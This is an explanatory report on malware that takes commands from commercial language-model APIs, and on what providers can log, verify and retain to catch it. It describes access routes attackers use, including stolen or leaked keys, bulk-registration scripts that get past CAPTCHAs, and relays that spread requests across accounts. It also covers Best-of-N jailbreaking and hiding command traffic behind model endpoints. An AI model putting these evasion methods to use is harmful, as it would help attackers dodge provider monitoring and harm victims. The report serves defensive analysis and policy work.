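# What AI model providers must do when malware takes its instructions from their APIs

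## How malware comes to take instructions from a commercial model

Model-calling malware is malicious software that sends requests to a large language model while running on a victim's computer or phone, and acts on the replies. Often no human reads a reply before the malware acts on it. In most criminal uses of AI, by contrast, a person asks a chatbot for help earlier in the attack, such as with drafting a phishing email or fixing code. The malware usually calls a commercial model, and the company that runs the model and answers requests over the internet (the provider) then unknowingly supplies a working part of the attack.

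CERT-UA, Ukraine's national computer emergency response team, disclosed the first publicly known example on 17 July 2025 in its alert *UAC-0001 cyberattacks on the security and defense sector using the LAMEHUG software* (2025). By the end of October 2026, security researchers had described about ten such malware families. Between them, they call models from OpenAI, Google, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, as well as Alibaba's Qwen models.

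Malware that uses a model appeals to attackers partly because it is harder to detect. *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference* (Fishbein, 2026) points out that code a model writes at run time has no fixed signature for security software to match. But an attacker who uses a commercial model depends on a company that can see the requests, looks for abuse and closes accounts. A payment method also leaves a trail for investigators. An attacker can avoid these risks by running a model on the infected machine itself, where no provider can see or stop the requests. PROMPTLOCK, a ransomware prototype that researchers at New York University built, works this way.

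### Requests, keys and command and control

A program reaches a commercial model through an application programming interface, or API. It sends a message to a fixed web address, called the endpoint. The message contains a secret string (the API key), the name of a model, the text for the model to work on (the prompt), and sometimes settings such as a maximum reply length. The provider runs the model on the text and returns the result in a structured format that software can process automatically. A shop's customer-service chatbot works this way, and so does the malware LAMEHUG. In the most common format, Chat Completions, which OpenAI introduced and many rivals copied, each request is independent, so the program must resend any earlier exchanges that are relevant.

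The provider uses the key to identify which account to charge and what that account may do. The key does not establish who is using it, because it works for anyone who has a copy. Fishbein notes that developers routinely leave keys inside apps and scripts, and malware can take them from infected machines. Mascellino (2026) reports in *NIK C2 Malware Can Use Victims’ OpenAI Keys for AI Queries* that NIK C2, a remote-control tool for Windows that surfaced in October 2026, can fall back on its victims' own OpenAI keys.

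Command and control, or C2, is the channel through which malware receives instructions and returns results. Traditionally, the implant, the part of the malware that runs on the victim's machine, contacts a server that the attacker operates. Defenders hunt for these servers because blocking one can cut off every implant that depends on it. Attackers have long responded by hiding their traffic inside legitimate web services that defenders are reluctant to block.

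MITRE ATT&CK's *LAMEHUG* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, classifies the malware's use of a model as two-way communication through a web service. The category fits imperfectly because a file-sharing site that carries command-and-control traffic passes on orders that an attacker wrote, whereas a language model composes them.

### One cycle of LAMEHUG

The campaign began with emails sent to executive bodies from a compromised mailbox, according to SSSCIP's *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025), a notice from the Ukrainian state service to which CERT-UA belongs. The emails claimed to come from a ministry representative. Each had a ZIP archive attached, which had a name that suggested a PDF but contained a program.

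Other copies of the malware posed as AI image generators. Splunk's *From Prompt to Payload*, an analysis of the code, shows that both disguises kept the victim busy while a second thread of the program worked in the background. One variant opened a dummy PDF with content aimed at a government body, and another actually generated images on request.

That thread obtained commands from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model specialised in programming, through the API of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Simonovich (2025), in *Cato CTRL™ Threat Research*, LAMEHUG carried fixed descriptions of what its developers wanted, and in the samples he examined these were encoded, which obscured their purpose. One request was for commands to inventory the computer and its network, and the other was for commands to gather the user's documents into a single folder. Both were for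 commands alone, which mattered because the reply went straight to the Windows command line.

Splunk's researchers intercepted the model's replies and found the commands LAMEHUG had requested, which used standard Windows utilities to list hardware, network settings and user accounts or to copy files. The malware then ran them. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), which calls the same malware PROMPTSTEAL, describes the commands as "blindly executed", meaning that neither a person nor the program checked them first. According to Google, these commands were not written into the malware, so it would have had nothing to run if the model had not replied.

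LAMEHUG collected the system information, together with Office, PDF and text files from the victim's Documents, Downloads and Desktop folders, and sent everything to infrastructure that the attackers controlled. One variant used an encrypted file transfer, and another used an ordinary web upload to a legitimate site that the attackers had broken into. Hugging Face's service received the request for commands and returned the commands, but none of the stolen files passed through it.

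More than one company provided that service. The endpoint addresses that Simonovich lists show that Hugging Face's router passed text requests to a host named Hyperbolic and image requests to another, Nebius. Hugging Face issued the access tokens (its term for API keys), but a different company ran the model. A duty placed on "the provider" may therefore apply to two firms that hold different records.

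CERT-UA linked the activity with moderate confidence to APT28, a hacking group controlled by Russian special services. Google and MITRE attribute it to APT28 without that qualification. CERT-UA's more cautious attribution is the better one to rely on, because the agency handled the incident.

Google and Simonovich also differ somewhat on how serious the operation was. Google called it the first time it had observed malware querying a language model in live operations. Simonovich thinks it was a trial run, because the code was simple, came in several variants and did not disguise its use of an AI service. Both views can be right, because a trial run on Ukrainian officials is still an attack on them.

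It is less clear where the tokens came from. Google thinks they were probably stolen, but gives no reason. Fishbein treats LAMEHUG as a case of free-tier use, since Hugging Face issues tokens without asking for a payment method and allows each one a few hundred requests an hour, so an attacker could register more. She adds that nobody has established whether the malware carries a token or registers one as it runs, which is hard to reconcile with Simonovich's count of about 270 tokens. A provider can disable a token that the attacker registered without harming anyone else, but disabling a stolen one cuts off service to the innocent customer it belongs to.

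### Four roles a provider can play

LAMEHUG used its model to write commands. Other malware families use models for different purposes, and the purpose determines what the provider receives and whether a safety-trained model might refuse.

A model can choose the malware's next action. PROMPTSPY, an Android backdoor described in the May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), sends Google's Gemini a description of what is on the phone's screen and receives instructions on where to tap or swipe. *New x47.c Windows Botnet Weaponizes xAI Grok, AI API Draining* (Arghire, 2026) reports that x47.c, software for running a botnet (a network of infected machines under common control), uses xAI's Grok to pick from a set of predefined actions. The company Qrator found the software being advertised, according to *Windows Botnet x47.c Offers AI API Draining, 18 Attack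 Methods* (Mascellino, 2026). *The Closed Quorum* (Fetterman, 2026) describes an implant, CLOSEDQUORUM, that puts the choice to a vote among up to four commercial models. In such cases, the reply may be only a menu item or a pair of coordinates, with nothing in it that looks harmful.

A provider has more to read when malware uses its model to write code on demand. The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) examines HONESTCUE, which requests source code from Gemini, compiles it in memory and uses it to download and launch more malware. This group also includes LAMEHUG and PROMPTFLUX, which prompts Gemini to rewrite PROMPTFLUX's own code.

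When malware uses a model to analyse stolen data, the prompt can include the victim's information. An operator using NIK C2 can collect passwords and keystrokes and have an OpenAI model examine them in the same session (Raghuprasad, 2026, *NIK C2*). In this case a human does read the reply, because the implant sends it to the operator's control panel.

Finally, a provider's service can just store and pass messages between attacker and implant, as it did for the SesameOp backdoor. Researchers at Akamai, an internet infrastructure company, found a related technique in a malware strain that tries to hide its C2 connection behind a legitimate model endpoint. The strain sends what looks like an encoded string where a normal client would follow the usual format. Training a model to refuse harmful requests does not help when the service only stores and passes messages, because nobody is asking the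 model for anything.

### Live operations and prototypes

Writers on this subject use "in the wild" loosely. Fishbein's list of "in the wild" cases includes PROMPTLOCK, which she describes as a proof of concept. A sample in a malware collection may prove only that somebody wrote the program.

| Family | Model it uses | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|
| LAMEHUG (PROMPTSTEAL) | Qwen, through Hugging Face | Live operations against Ukraine, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group |
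| QUIETVAULT | Whatever AI command-line tool the victim has installed | Live operations, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group |
| NIK C2 | OpenAI | Raghuprasad found an active server and has moderate confidence that this is more than a proof of concept |
| x47.c | xAI's Grok | An advertised product, according to Mascellino |
| PROMPTSPY | Gemini | Google Threat Intelligence Group disabled the assets behind it but names no victims |
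| CLOSEDQUORUM | DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Gemini | No confirmed deployment; the public copy has placeholder keys, Fetterman found |
| HONESTCUE | Gemini | Probably at the proof-of-concept stage, in the view of Google Threat Intelligence Group |
| PROMPTFLUX | Gemini | Experimental, and unable to compromise a victim's device when Google Threat Intelligence Group examined it |
| PROMPTLOCK | A model on the infected machine | University prototype, according to Fishbein |

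There is firm evidence of harm for only a few of the named programs, mainly LAMEHUG and QUIETVAULT. QUIETVAULT steals developers' credentials and then uses the victim's own AI tools to search for more. The evidence for NIK C2 is the next strongest.

A provider cannot ignore a malware family just because it is still a prototype. An author who tests malware against a commercial API sends real requests under a real key, perhaps months before there is a victim, and that may be the easiest time to catch it.

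### What the provider sees in one request

When an infected machine sends a request, the provider can record the API key, the internet address the request came from, the time, and the text of the prompt and reply.

The API key leads to an account and whatever the provider knows about its holder, who may be the attacker, a customer whose key was stolen, or the victim. The IP address can also belong to someone other than the attacker. Raghuprasad found that NIK C2 sends its requests from the infected computer, so OpenAI sees the victim's address. If a request passes through an intermediary, as LAMEHUG's did, the company that runs the model may see only the intermediary's address. The time of a single request is of very little use until there are others to compare it with.

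That leaves the text of the requests, which can look harmless. Google's analysts judged that HONESTCUE's prompt was not malicious in itself, and that nobody would be likely to consider it malicious without the surrounding malware. LAMEHUG's requests look more suspicious, especially the one for copying documents, but Splunk points out that administrators often use some of the same Windows utilities for inventory and diagnostics. An administrator could reasonably ask a model how to do those tasks.

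The provider does not see the infected machine. It cannot tell from the request what program sent it, or whether the computer's owner knows the program is there. It also does not see the attacker, who takes no part in the connection between the implant and the API, or what happens to the reply. The same commands might run within a second on a ministry computer or sit unused in a trainee's notes.

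A malware analyst with a copy of the implant can read its prompts, find any key inside it and watch what it does with the model's answers, but cannot see who owns the account or how many other machines are using it. The model provider is in nearly the opposite position, so neither can reconstruct the whole attack alone.

### Three states of knowledge

What anyone can fairly ask of a provider depends on what it knew at the time. Three states are worth separating.

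*No sign* means the provider has no information that distinguishes the request from ordinary use. A single HONESTCUE request from an account with an unremarkable history would be an example.

*Signs it could have noticed* means that the provider has access to evidence of misuse but nobody there has connected it. For example, the same two prompts might arrive word for word from dozens of unrelated addresses, each time with a demand for bare commands. Any one of those requests could be innocent, but the pattern is difficult to explain away. People will argue about this state most, because it depends on how much a provider ought to record and how hard it ought to look.

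A provider has *specific notice* when it knows that a particular account, key or request has been tied to malware, whether outsiders or its own investigators made the connection. Google had specific notice of PROMPTFLUX because its analysts had samples containing a Gemini key, and it disabled the assets associated with the activity. General awareness that malware is using a model is not specific notice. CERT-UA's alert, for example, reported that malware was calling a Qwen model through Hugging Face. That is enough to start a search, but identifying a customer would take more, such as a list of the tokens the malware used.

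Each state applies to one company and one account at one moment, and it can change even when the traffic does not. A prompt that meant nothing the day before CERT-UA's alert could be a recognisable sign the day after. Two companies that serve the same request may also be in different states. If an analyst had sent Hugging Face the LAMEHUG tokens, Hugging Face would have had specific notice, while the host running Qwen might still have had no sign.

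## Checking who the customer is before granting access

A provider's first chance to stop malware that calls its model comes when somebody opens an account. Banks must verify their customers' identities, a practice called "know your customer" (KYC), and some researchers and officials want a version of it for AI. How much it would help depends on how attackers get access, because a check at sign-up doesn't stop those who get in without opening an account.

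### How attackers get access

An attacker can get API access by opening a free account. Fishbein lists seven services that run models for others and offer permanent free tiers without requiring a payment card. Six require only an email address, which can be disposable. The seventh, Mistral, also requires a verified phone number. A few other services accept requests without an account.

Free tiers limit how much each account can use, but malware may need very little. SambaNova allows 20 free requests a day, Cohere allows 1,000 a month, and Groq allows up to 14,400 a day on its smallest model. LAMEHUG needed about two replies per machine. At that rate, Cohere's allowance would cover 500 infected machines a month and Groq's about 7,000 a day. PROMPTSPY, which sends descriptions of the phone's screen as it works, would use up these allowances much sooner. A limit low enough to stop LAMEHUG would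 also leave students with almost no requests to learn with.

An attacker who needs more accounts can open them in bulk. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in May 2026 that UNC6201, a group it links to China, had tried to use a public script that registers premium accounts and immediately cancels them. The script supposedly gets past CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to block bots) and completes text-message verification automatically. Google describes only attempted use, so the script may not have worked, but the attempt shows that attackers want a supply of disposable accounts.

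Resellers put another business between the attacker and the provider. Fishbein describes services that accept cryptocurrency without checking the buyer's identity, then fund a legitimate account for the buyer. The provider can close that account, but it has no usable identity information for pursuing the buyer.

A related method is relay software, which pools many accounts behind one address and can hide the pattern of any one user's traffic. Google saw UNC5673, another group it links to China, use a relay that combined Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts. A report from the House Foreign Affairs Committee, quoted in ASIS International's *Distillation AI Systems*, describes relays that spread requests over "thousands of fraudulent accounts". The committee was investigating how Chinese firms keep their access to American models, not malware, but a malware operator could use the same relays.

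Other attackers use someone else's key. Fishbein searched VirusTotal, a service where people upload suspicious files for checking, and found 647 different AI keys in the files, about 62% of them for Gemini. She tested the keys without sending any prompts, and about 99.5% no longer worked. The three that did were Gemini keys that developers had left in Android apps. She infers that providers search VirusTotal for their own keys and revoke them. That is plausible, though many of the files were old and some keys may have expired. Either way, providers can search VirusTotal too, so these results are weak evidence of whether a key recently stolen from a developer's laptop would still work.

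Many organisations run a gateway, a program that holds keys for several AI providers and forwards requests to them. Fishbein's scan of exposed servers found that about 24% of those running LocalAI, a popular gateway, were forwarding requests to companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google with live keys. Anyone who could reach one of these servers could use its keys without ever seeing them. Keys can also leak in bulk. In March 2026 a criminal group called TeamPCP claimed to have compromised LiteLLM, a widely used gateway package, and Google warned that this could expose many AI keys.

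For most of the known malware families, nobody has established how the operators got access to a model. PROMPTFLUX carried a key in its code, and so did MalTerminal, which uses OpenAI's GPT-4 to write ransomware or a remote-control tool. Fishbein could not tell whether those keys came from free accounts, middlemen or theft. The source of LAMEHUG's tokens is also unclear, while QUIETVAULT and NIK C2 can use the victim's own access. PROMPTSPY's operators can send it a replacement Gemini key through its command-and-control channel, so they evidently expected to lose keys and find more. The available evidence doesn't show what share of the malware a sign-up check would have stopped.

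### Which check stops which route

A check can still be judged by how it works. The table lists four common checks, from least to most intrusive. The entry on phone numbers and bulk registration is based on Google's account of the UNC6201 script, and the rest is inferred from what each check establishes.

| Route | Phone number | Payment card | Identity document | Company verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
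| One free account | Small obstacle | Leaves a trail, unless the card is stolen or anonymous | Stops an attacker without a false or borrowed document | Stops most attackers, and every hobbyist |
| Accounts registered in bulk | Weak, because scripts claim to automate it | Raises the cost and helps to link accounts | Strong if each document works only once | Strong, unless the attacker has a supply of shell companies |
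| Reseller or relay | Identifies the middleman at best | The middleman pays | Identifies the middleman at best | Can expose a reseller, but not its customers |
| Leaked or stolen key | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Somebody else's open gateway | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |

All four checks identify whoever opened the account, so they work against free and bulk-registered accounts, which attackers open themselves. They don't stop an attacker who uses a stolen key. A key stolen from a fully verified bank works as well as one stolen from an anonymous hobbyist, and may attract less suspicion.

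To prevent bulk registration, a provider needs to know whether a customer has had an account before more than it needs to know the customer's name. A ban lasts if each person can open only one account, but it merely inconveniences an attacker whose script can open another within minutes.

### Proposals to make checks compulsory

BlueDot Impact explains in an introduction to "KYC (know your customer) for AI" that the term can mean two kinds of check. Companies that rent out computing power could check the developers who train models on it, or AI companies could check the people who use their models. Only checks on users would affect malware that calls a commercial API, but the best-developed American proposals concern computing power.

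Janet Egan and Lennart Heim made an early case for checking developers in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). They wanted the US government to ensure that computing companies identify and verify their clients, much as banks do. The checks were meant to warn officials of sudden or dangerous advances in AI and to close loopholes in export controls.

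Heim and Egan later defended the scheme as practical in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service*, noting that cloud companies already measure each customer's use for billing and can cut it off at any time. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) went further in *Governing Through the Cloud*, arguing that computing companies should have legal obligations related to AI development and deployment.

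Official policy was moving in a similar direction. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, contained KYC requirements for cloud companies. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to carry them out, along with an older order from the end of the first Trump administration. The law firm Blank Rome divides the proposal into three parts:

- American cloud infrastructure companies and their foreign resellers would have to run a written programme for identifying customers.
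- Commerce could restrict or prohibit access by particular foreign persons, or by people in particular countries.
- Companies would have to report foreign persons who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

The Commerce Department's proposed rule probably would not have covered an ordinary model API. Cozen O'Connor's *U.S. Department of Commerce Proposes a New KYC Rule* (2024) quotes the definition of a covered product, which includes free trials but requires that the customer can "deploy and run software that is not predefined". A customer of a model API sends text to a model that the provider has chosen and runs. However, Commerce read the definition broadly enough to include proxy services and content delivery networks, according to Slack, Duffy and colleagues in *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, so a government lawyer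 might have tried to extend it to model APIs.

The reporting duty would not have addressed the problem either. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* explains that it would have applied when a company knew of the training or was aware of a high probability of it. An attacker who queries a finished model is not training anything. The draft's treatment of resellers is the part most worth copying for model APIs, because requiring resellers to identify their own customers fills a gap left by the provider's checks.

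Commerce stopped taking comments on the proposed rule in April 2024, and President Trump revoked Order 14110 in January 2025. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted, based on a March 2025 copy. In 2026, VOVE ID's *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers* still described the final rule as pending. VOVE ID, which sells identity checks, calls the direction of regulation "unambiguous", but a rule that is still a draft after two years is poor evidence for that.

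In 2026 Congress turned to model APIs themselves, but over a different problem, known as distillation. American AI companies had complained that Chinese firms were sending huge numbers of requests to American models and using the answers to train rival models. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) and the U.S. Senate's *BLADE Act* (2026) are attempts to stop this.

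Under either bill, the government would identify the firms responsible and publish a list of them. It would also look for "fraudulent account network providers", meaning foreign businesses that knowingly supply accounts to users whom a model owner has excluded because of their location. The bills differ mainly on punishment. The House version would allow the president to impose sanctions, while the Senate version would require them unless the president issued a waiver.

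Neither bill would require providers to verify their customers. But if a provider chooses to check identities, evading those checks is one of the things that could turn unauthorised copying into a "model extraction attack" under either bill.

The definition of an account network does not depend on what the buyer does with the account, so a Russian reseller that supplied a Russian hacking group might fall within it. But both bills protect only closed models with American owners, so they would not have helped with LAMEHUG, which used Qwen, an open model from a Chinese company.

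Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* notes that if the US government put Chinese AI labs on its export blacklist, American cloud companies and API intermediaries would have to check whether they were dealing with those labs or their affiliates. Checking for known names would miss an attacker using a false one.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced its bill on 22 April 2026, and Just Security reported that Congress might add it to the annual defence bill. Senators introduced their bill, the *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026*, on 5 August, and it went to the Senate Banking Committee.

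The closest thing to a compulsory identity check on AI users is the GUARD Act, a child-protection bill. The text on the legislation tracker Bill Sponsor would require chatbot companies to verify users' ages with government identification or another commercially reasonable method. A House version, the *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2026*, followed on 30 April. IBTimes UK's *What Is GUARD Act?* reports that the definition of a chatbot is broad enough to cover customer-support systems and AI search. But verifying that a user is an adult does little to establish whether they are a criminal, and a program calling an API probably does not count as a chatbot user at all.

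### What providers check now

OpenAI has the most detailed public system. It introduced organisation verification in April 2025. At that time, one government identity document could verify one organisation every 90 days, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). The current terms in OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* are stricter and let an individual verify only one account or organisation. The applicant needs a physical document from a supported country and may have to provide a selfie for comparison.

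OpenAI may ask a business for its registration number, official documents and intended use, and can check these against public records. It decides which products need a personal check, which need a business check and which need both.

This system controls access to particular models and features, not to the API itself, and applicants whom OpenAI rejects keep their existing access. An attacker who wants a few Windows commands from an ordinary model therefore has no reason to apply. According to OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?*, the company also checks users more broadly, occasionally asking for government identification to confirm they are eligible for its services, and makes no exceptions.

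A separate programme covers cybersecurity, where the same request can come from a defender or a criminal. OpenAI launched it in February alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, then the company's most capable model for such work (*Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026). OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes how the company added tiers in April, giving customers more powerful tools if they passed stronger verification, and began a limited preview of a specialised model in May.

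The programme is now called Daybreak Access and has two tiers, Blue and Red. OpenAI requires individuals to have a paid plan, verify their identity and protect their account with a physical security key, according to its troubleshooting guide. Organisations go through a separate process. Approved users get fewer refusals, but OpenAI still blocks requests that look abusive.

A physical security key protects the login, which makes a verified person's account harder to take over, but it does not protect an API key that somebody has already copied. For its specialised GPT-6 Cyber model, OpenAI also requires the customer's requests to come from internet addresses on an approved list. Malware that sends its requests directly from infected machines would fail that check even with a valid key. This control addresses stolen keys more directly than the others here, and it needs no identity document.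 It suits a company whose requests come from a few fixed servers better than a developer who moves between home, office and café.

Anthropic took a narrower approach with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it judged too good at finding and exploiting security flaws for wide release. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported in April that only about 40 organisations were getting access. A provider can vet 40 organisations far more thoroughly than thousands of strangers, but this leaves out nearly every defender. Google's May report focuses on what happens after access is granted. It describes disabling malicious Gemini accounts and suggests that providers look for network traffic associated with relay services.

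These programmes restrict access to the most dangerous capabilities, but the malware on record has mostly used less capable models. PROMPTSPY called Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model. PROMPTFLUX used a version of Gemini 1.5 Flash, and LAMEHUG used an open coding model. Restricting only a provider's best models would not have blocked any of the three. Such restrictions make more sense against a future implant that needs to find new vulnerabilities by itself.

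### The case against identity checks, and the replies

Identity checks exclude people who have done nothing wrong. OpenAI accepts documents only from certain countries, rejects digital identity cards, and will not manually overturn a decision or explain it in detail. Defenders in some regions cannot use Daybreak. OpenAI also removed some individuals' Daybreak Blue access after finding a technical fault in its verification process, and told them to apply again.

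Privacy groups object to the loss of anonymity. In its campaign against the GUARD Act, EFF, a digital rights organisation, argues that making AI companies collect identity data would chill speech online. A journalist investigating a government or a researcher studying a hacking group has reason to worry, because a verified account ties their questions to their legal name. The risk depends partly on how long the provider keeps prompts.

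Identity documents collected to verify customers are a target for thieves. When OpenAI introduced organisation verification, a developer complained in *OpenAI Non-Announcement*, a thread on the company's forum, that biometric data could end up for sale if a verification partner went bankrupt or was hacked. NetChoice's *Senate Judiciary Should Oppose Digital ID Mandate for Chatbots* cites warnings from more than 430 privacy and security experts about government identity mandates for digital tools. NetChoice has an interest in opposing the checks because it lobbies for technology companies, which would have to pay for them, but stored passports would still be at risk of theft.

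Careful drafting can reduce this risk. Biometric Update's *US lawmakers move to restrict AI chatbots used by kids* reports that the GUARD Act would require companies to collect as little data as possible, encrypt it in transit, delete it when they no longer reasonably need it, and not share it. A company that hired an outside verifier would remain liable. Similar conditions could apply to checks on API customers, though a breach would still expose whatever data the company held at the time.

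Identity checks are hardest for small providers to afford. A company that gives a user 20 free requests a day earns nothing from that user and is unlikely to pay for a passport check. If the law required one, the company would probably end its free tier, which would also push beginners and unfunded researchers towards the largest companies. Requiring a phone number or card costs less but keeps out fewer attackers.

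The hardest objection to answer is that customer checks push attackers elsewhere instead of stopping them. Attackers who cannot open an account can use a laxer service, run an open model on hardware they control, or steal a key. A stolen key is in one way worse than an account the attacker opened, because revoking it also cuts off its innocent owner. Still, some attackers will not bother to move, and others will settle for a weaker model or take on more risk, though nobody has measured how many would do either.

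Supporters of lighter regulation would partly address these concerns by asking customers for proof only when the stakes justify it. In cybersecurity, OpenAI and Anthropic already tie access to how capable the model is. LawAI, writing about distillation, similarly wants policy to focus on illegitimate access to models.

Providers could also ask for proof of identity once an account passes a certain level of use. They already meter usage, so this would be fairly easy to run, and it would make it harder for resellers and relays to send a lot of traffic through a few accounts. However, a relay with thousands of accounts could keep each one below the threshold, and an implant that makes two requests per victim might never come near it.

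A check that depends on risk is better suited to malware. A new account would start with a small usage allowance and little paperwork, and the provider would ask for more identification when something looked wrong, such as a cluster of new accounts sending the same unusual prompt. Most honest users would never have to show a passport. An attacker could abandon the account instead of answering, but the provider would have stopped that account without proving who was behind it. An innocent user who was flagged would need a quick way to appeal and an option that did not require a passport. The method works only if the provider notices the warning signs, which depends on what records it keeps and whether anyone may read them.

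## What a provider may log, read and keep

A provider can notice that a dozen new accounts are sending the same strange prompt only if it keeps some record of what they send. The large providers usually keep these records for a month or two. They also offer contracts under which they keep almost nothing, and some traffic reaches their models through other companies that have their own rules.

The text is unusually sensitive in these cases. An employee who reads one of NIK C2's prompts to investigate password theft may also see the stolen passwords.

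### How long the text lasts

OpenAI logs almost all use of its API to look for abuse. The logs can hold prompts, replies and the results of classifiers, programs that sort text into categories such as harmless or suspicious. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* gives the company's general rules for business customers. Google's *Abuse monitoring* covers the Gemini API for developers, but different terms apply to Gemini customers on Google Cloud. For open models, Hugging Face's *Security & Compliance* covers the routing service that LAMEHUG used.

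| Service and date of terms | Ordinary prompts and replies | Flagged prompts and replies | Who may read them |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API, November 2026 | Up to 30 days | Longer if reasonably necessary to prevent harm | Some contracts rule out human review |
| Anthropic API, June 2026 | Up to 30 days | Up to 2 years | For its most capable models, a few approved reviewers, for example after a flag |
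| Gemini API, February 2026 | 55 days | 55 days | Authorised employees, after a flag |
| Google Cloud, most Google models, November 2026 | No routine logging | Prompts for up to 90 days | Authorised employees, except where the customer has a Cloud Master Agreement |
| Hugging Face router, undated | No storage | No storage | Nobody at Hugging Face, but the company running the model has its own rules |

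Providers usually delete a prompt within weeks if no classifier flags it. If an analyst obtains a malware sample two months after it last called a model, OpenAI and Google will ordinarily have deleted the prompts it sent. Whether the evidence survives therefore depends largely on whether a classifier flagged the prompt at the time.

Anthropic's descriptions differ slightly. In June 2026 the company told API customers that it deleted prompts and replies within 30 days. By late November, its *API and data retention* said that the company kept no conversation text by default, except for its most capable models. Both statements can be true if 30 days is a maximum, but an investigator could not tell from them whether last week's traffic to an older Claude model still exists.

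Providers keep text longer for some features because customers need it stored. The SesameOp backdoor passed its messages through OpenAI's Assistants API. OpenAI keeps objects stored there until the customer deletes them, and then for another 30 days. An investigator who moved quickly might recover the whole exchange between attacker and implant, which would be much harder with LAMEHUG.

Hugging Face keeps debugging logs for up to 30 days, but without user data or access tokens. If it had the same policy in July 2025, it could not have searched its past traffic for LAMEHUG's prompts after CERT-UA's alert. It would have had to watch for new requests or ask the host that ran Qwen. Such hosts may not keep prompts either. DeepInfra's *Data privacy* describes a common approach for open models. The company generally logs a request's identifier, cost and settings but not its content, though it reserves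 the right to log a small portion of requests for debugging or security.

Free accounts can expose a victim's data to more readers. Google's *Data Logging and Sharing* explains that under the company's terms for unpaid services, human reviewers may read and annotate what developers send. They do this to improve Google's products, so a description of a victim's screen, such as PROMPTSPY sends, could reach someone who is not looking for abuse. The April 2025 version of Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* extended the stricter rules for paid accounts to free users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. But that protection depends on where the account holder is, so it does not cover a victim in Berlin if the attacker registered the key outside those regions.

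### Traffic the developer barely sees

The company that built a model often does not handle the requests to it. Amazon sells access to Claude through its Bedrock service, and Google sells a version that it manages in its own cloud. In both cases, the cloud company processes the customer's data under its own retention rules, so Anthropic may have no prompts to search when an analyst reports malware that uses one of its older models.

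Google has partly closed this gap for the most powerful models. It logs every prompt and reply for Claude Fable and Mythos, and for OpenAI's Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna models, and keeps the logs for up to 30 days. Google and the model's developer both run automated tools on the logs. Customers who want Fable 5 must also agree to share this data with Anthropic. Some approved projects are exempt.

Zero data retention contracts create a wider gap, because the provider does not store prompts and replies once it has answered. OpenAI approves each customer individually for such a contract and makes the customer responsible for ensuring that its users follow OpenAI's rules. This works reasonably well for a bank whose users are its employees, but less well for a company that resells access to strangers.

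Vercel, which offers many companies' models through one gateway, offers zero retention to any account that has paid for a plan or credits. Customers can turn it on for a single request at no extra cost. DigitalOcean does not store what its customers' AI agents send to or receive from OpenAI and Anthropic models, and says zero retention covers its OpenAI traffic. LiveKit, which hosts voice applications, refuses to use any model provider that logs requests. An attacker with a working payment card might therefore get zero retention from a middleman without being assessed by the model's developer. The developer has made the middleman responsible for policing that attacker, but the middleman may not have kept any text either.

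Zero retention has exceptions. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers and may keep flagged text for up to two years. OpenAI keeps images that appear to show child sexual abuse. It can also withdraw zero retention from a particular customer for particular models to investigate or prevent severe risks, then keep flagged text and have staff read it. It must first tell the customer in writing. This is fair to a business with a stolen key, but it would alert an attacker who held the account.

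### The dispute over keeping nothing

Anthropic ended zero retention for its strongest models in June 2026, when it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Its *Covered Models* sets a default minimum retention period of 30 days for these models and their successors, including on other companies' clouds. Anthropic keeps the data because some attacks show up only across many requests, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. In Best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt until one gets past the model's safeguards. Spying and extortion campaigns can be equally hard to recognise from one prompt.

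CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that, because of the new rule, Microsoft restricted its internal use of the models, and banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt them. These organisations hold information that only certain people may see, such as privileged legal documents. If another company stores their data, they may also have to notify every client and rewrite contracts.

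A court can order a provider to hand over anything it keeps. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) describes a ruling of 5 January 2026 that upheld orders for OpenAI to produce 20 million de-identified ChatGPT logs in a copyright case, although the people who wrote those chats had no part in the dispute. Google's notice of the 55-day logging it began in December 2024 also allowed for legally required disclosures, which the software developer Simon Willison took to mean that someone could subpoena the logs.

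These are good reasons for a bank to want its prompts deleted. But if somebody steals the bank's API key and the bank kept no logs of its own, deletion makes it impossible to establish what the thief asked for or whose files the thief sent. Anthropic made a related point in September in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, writing that stolen business credentials are difficult to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour.

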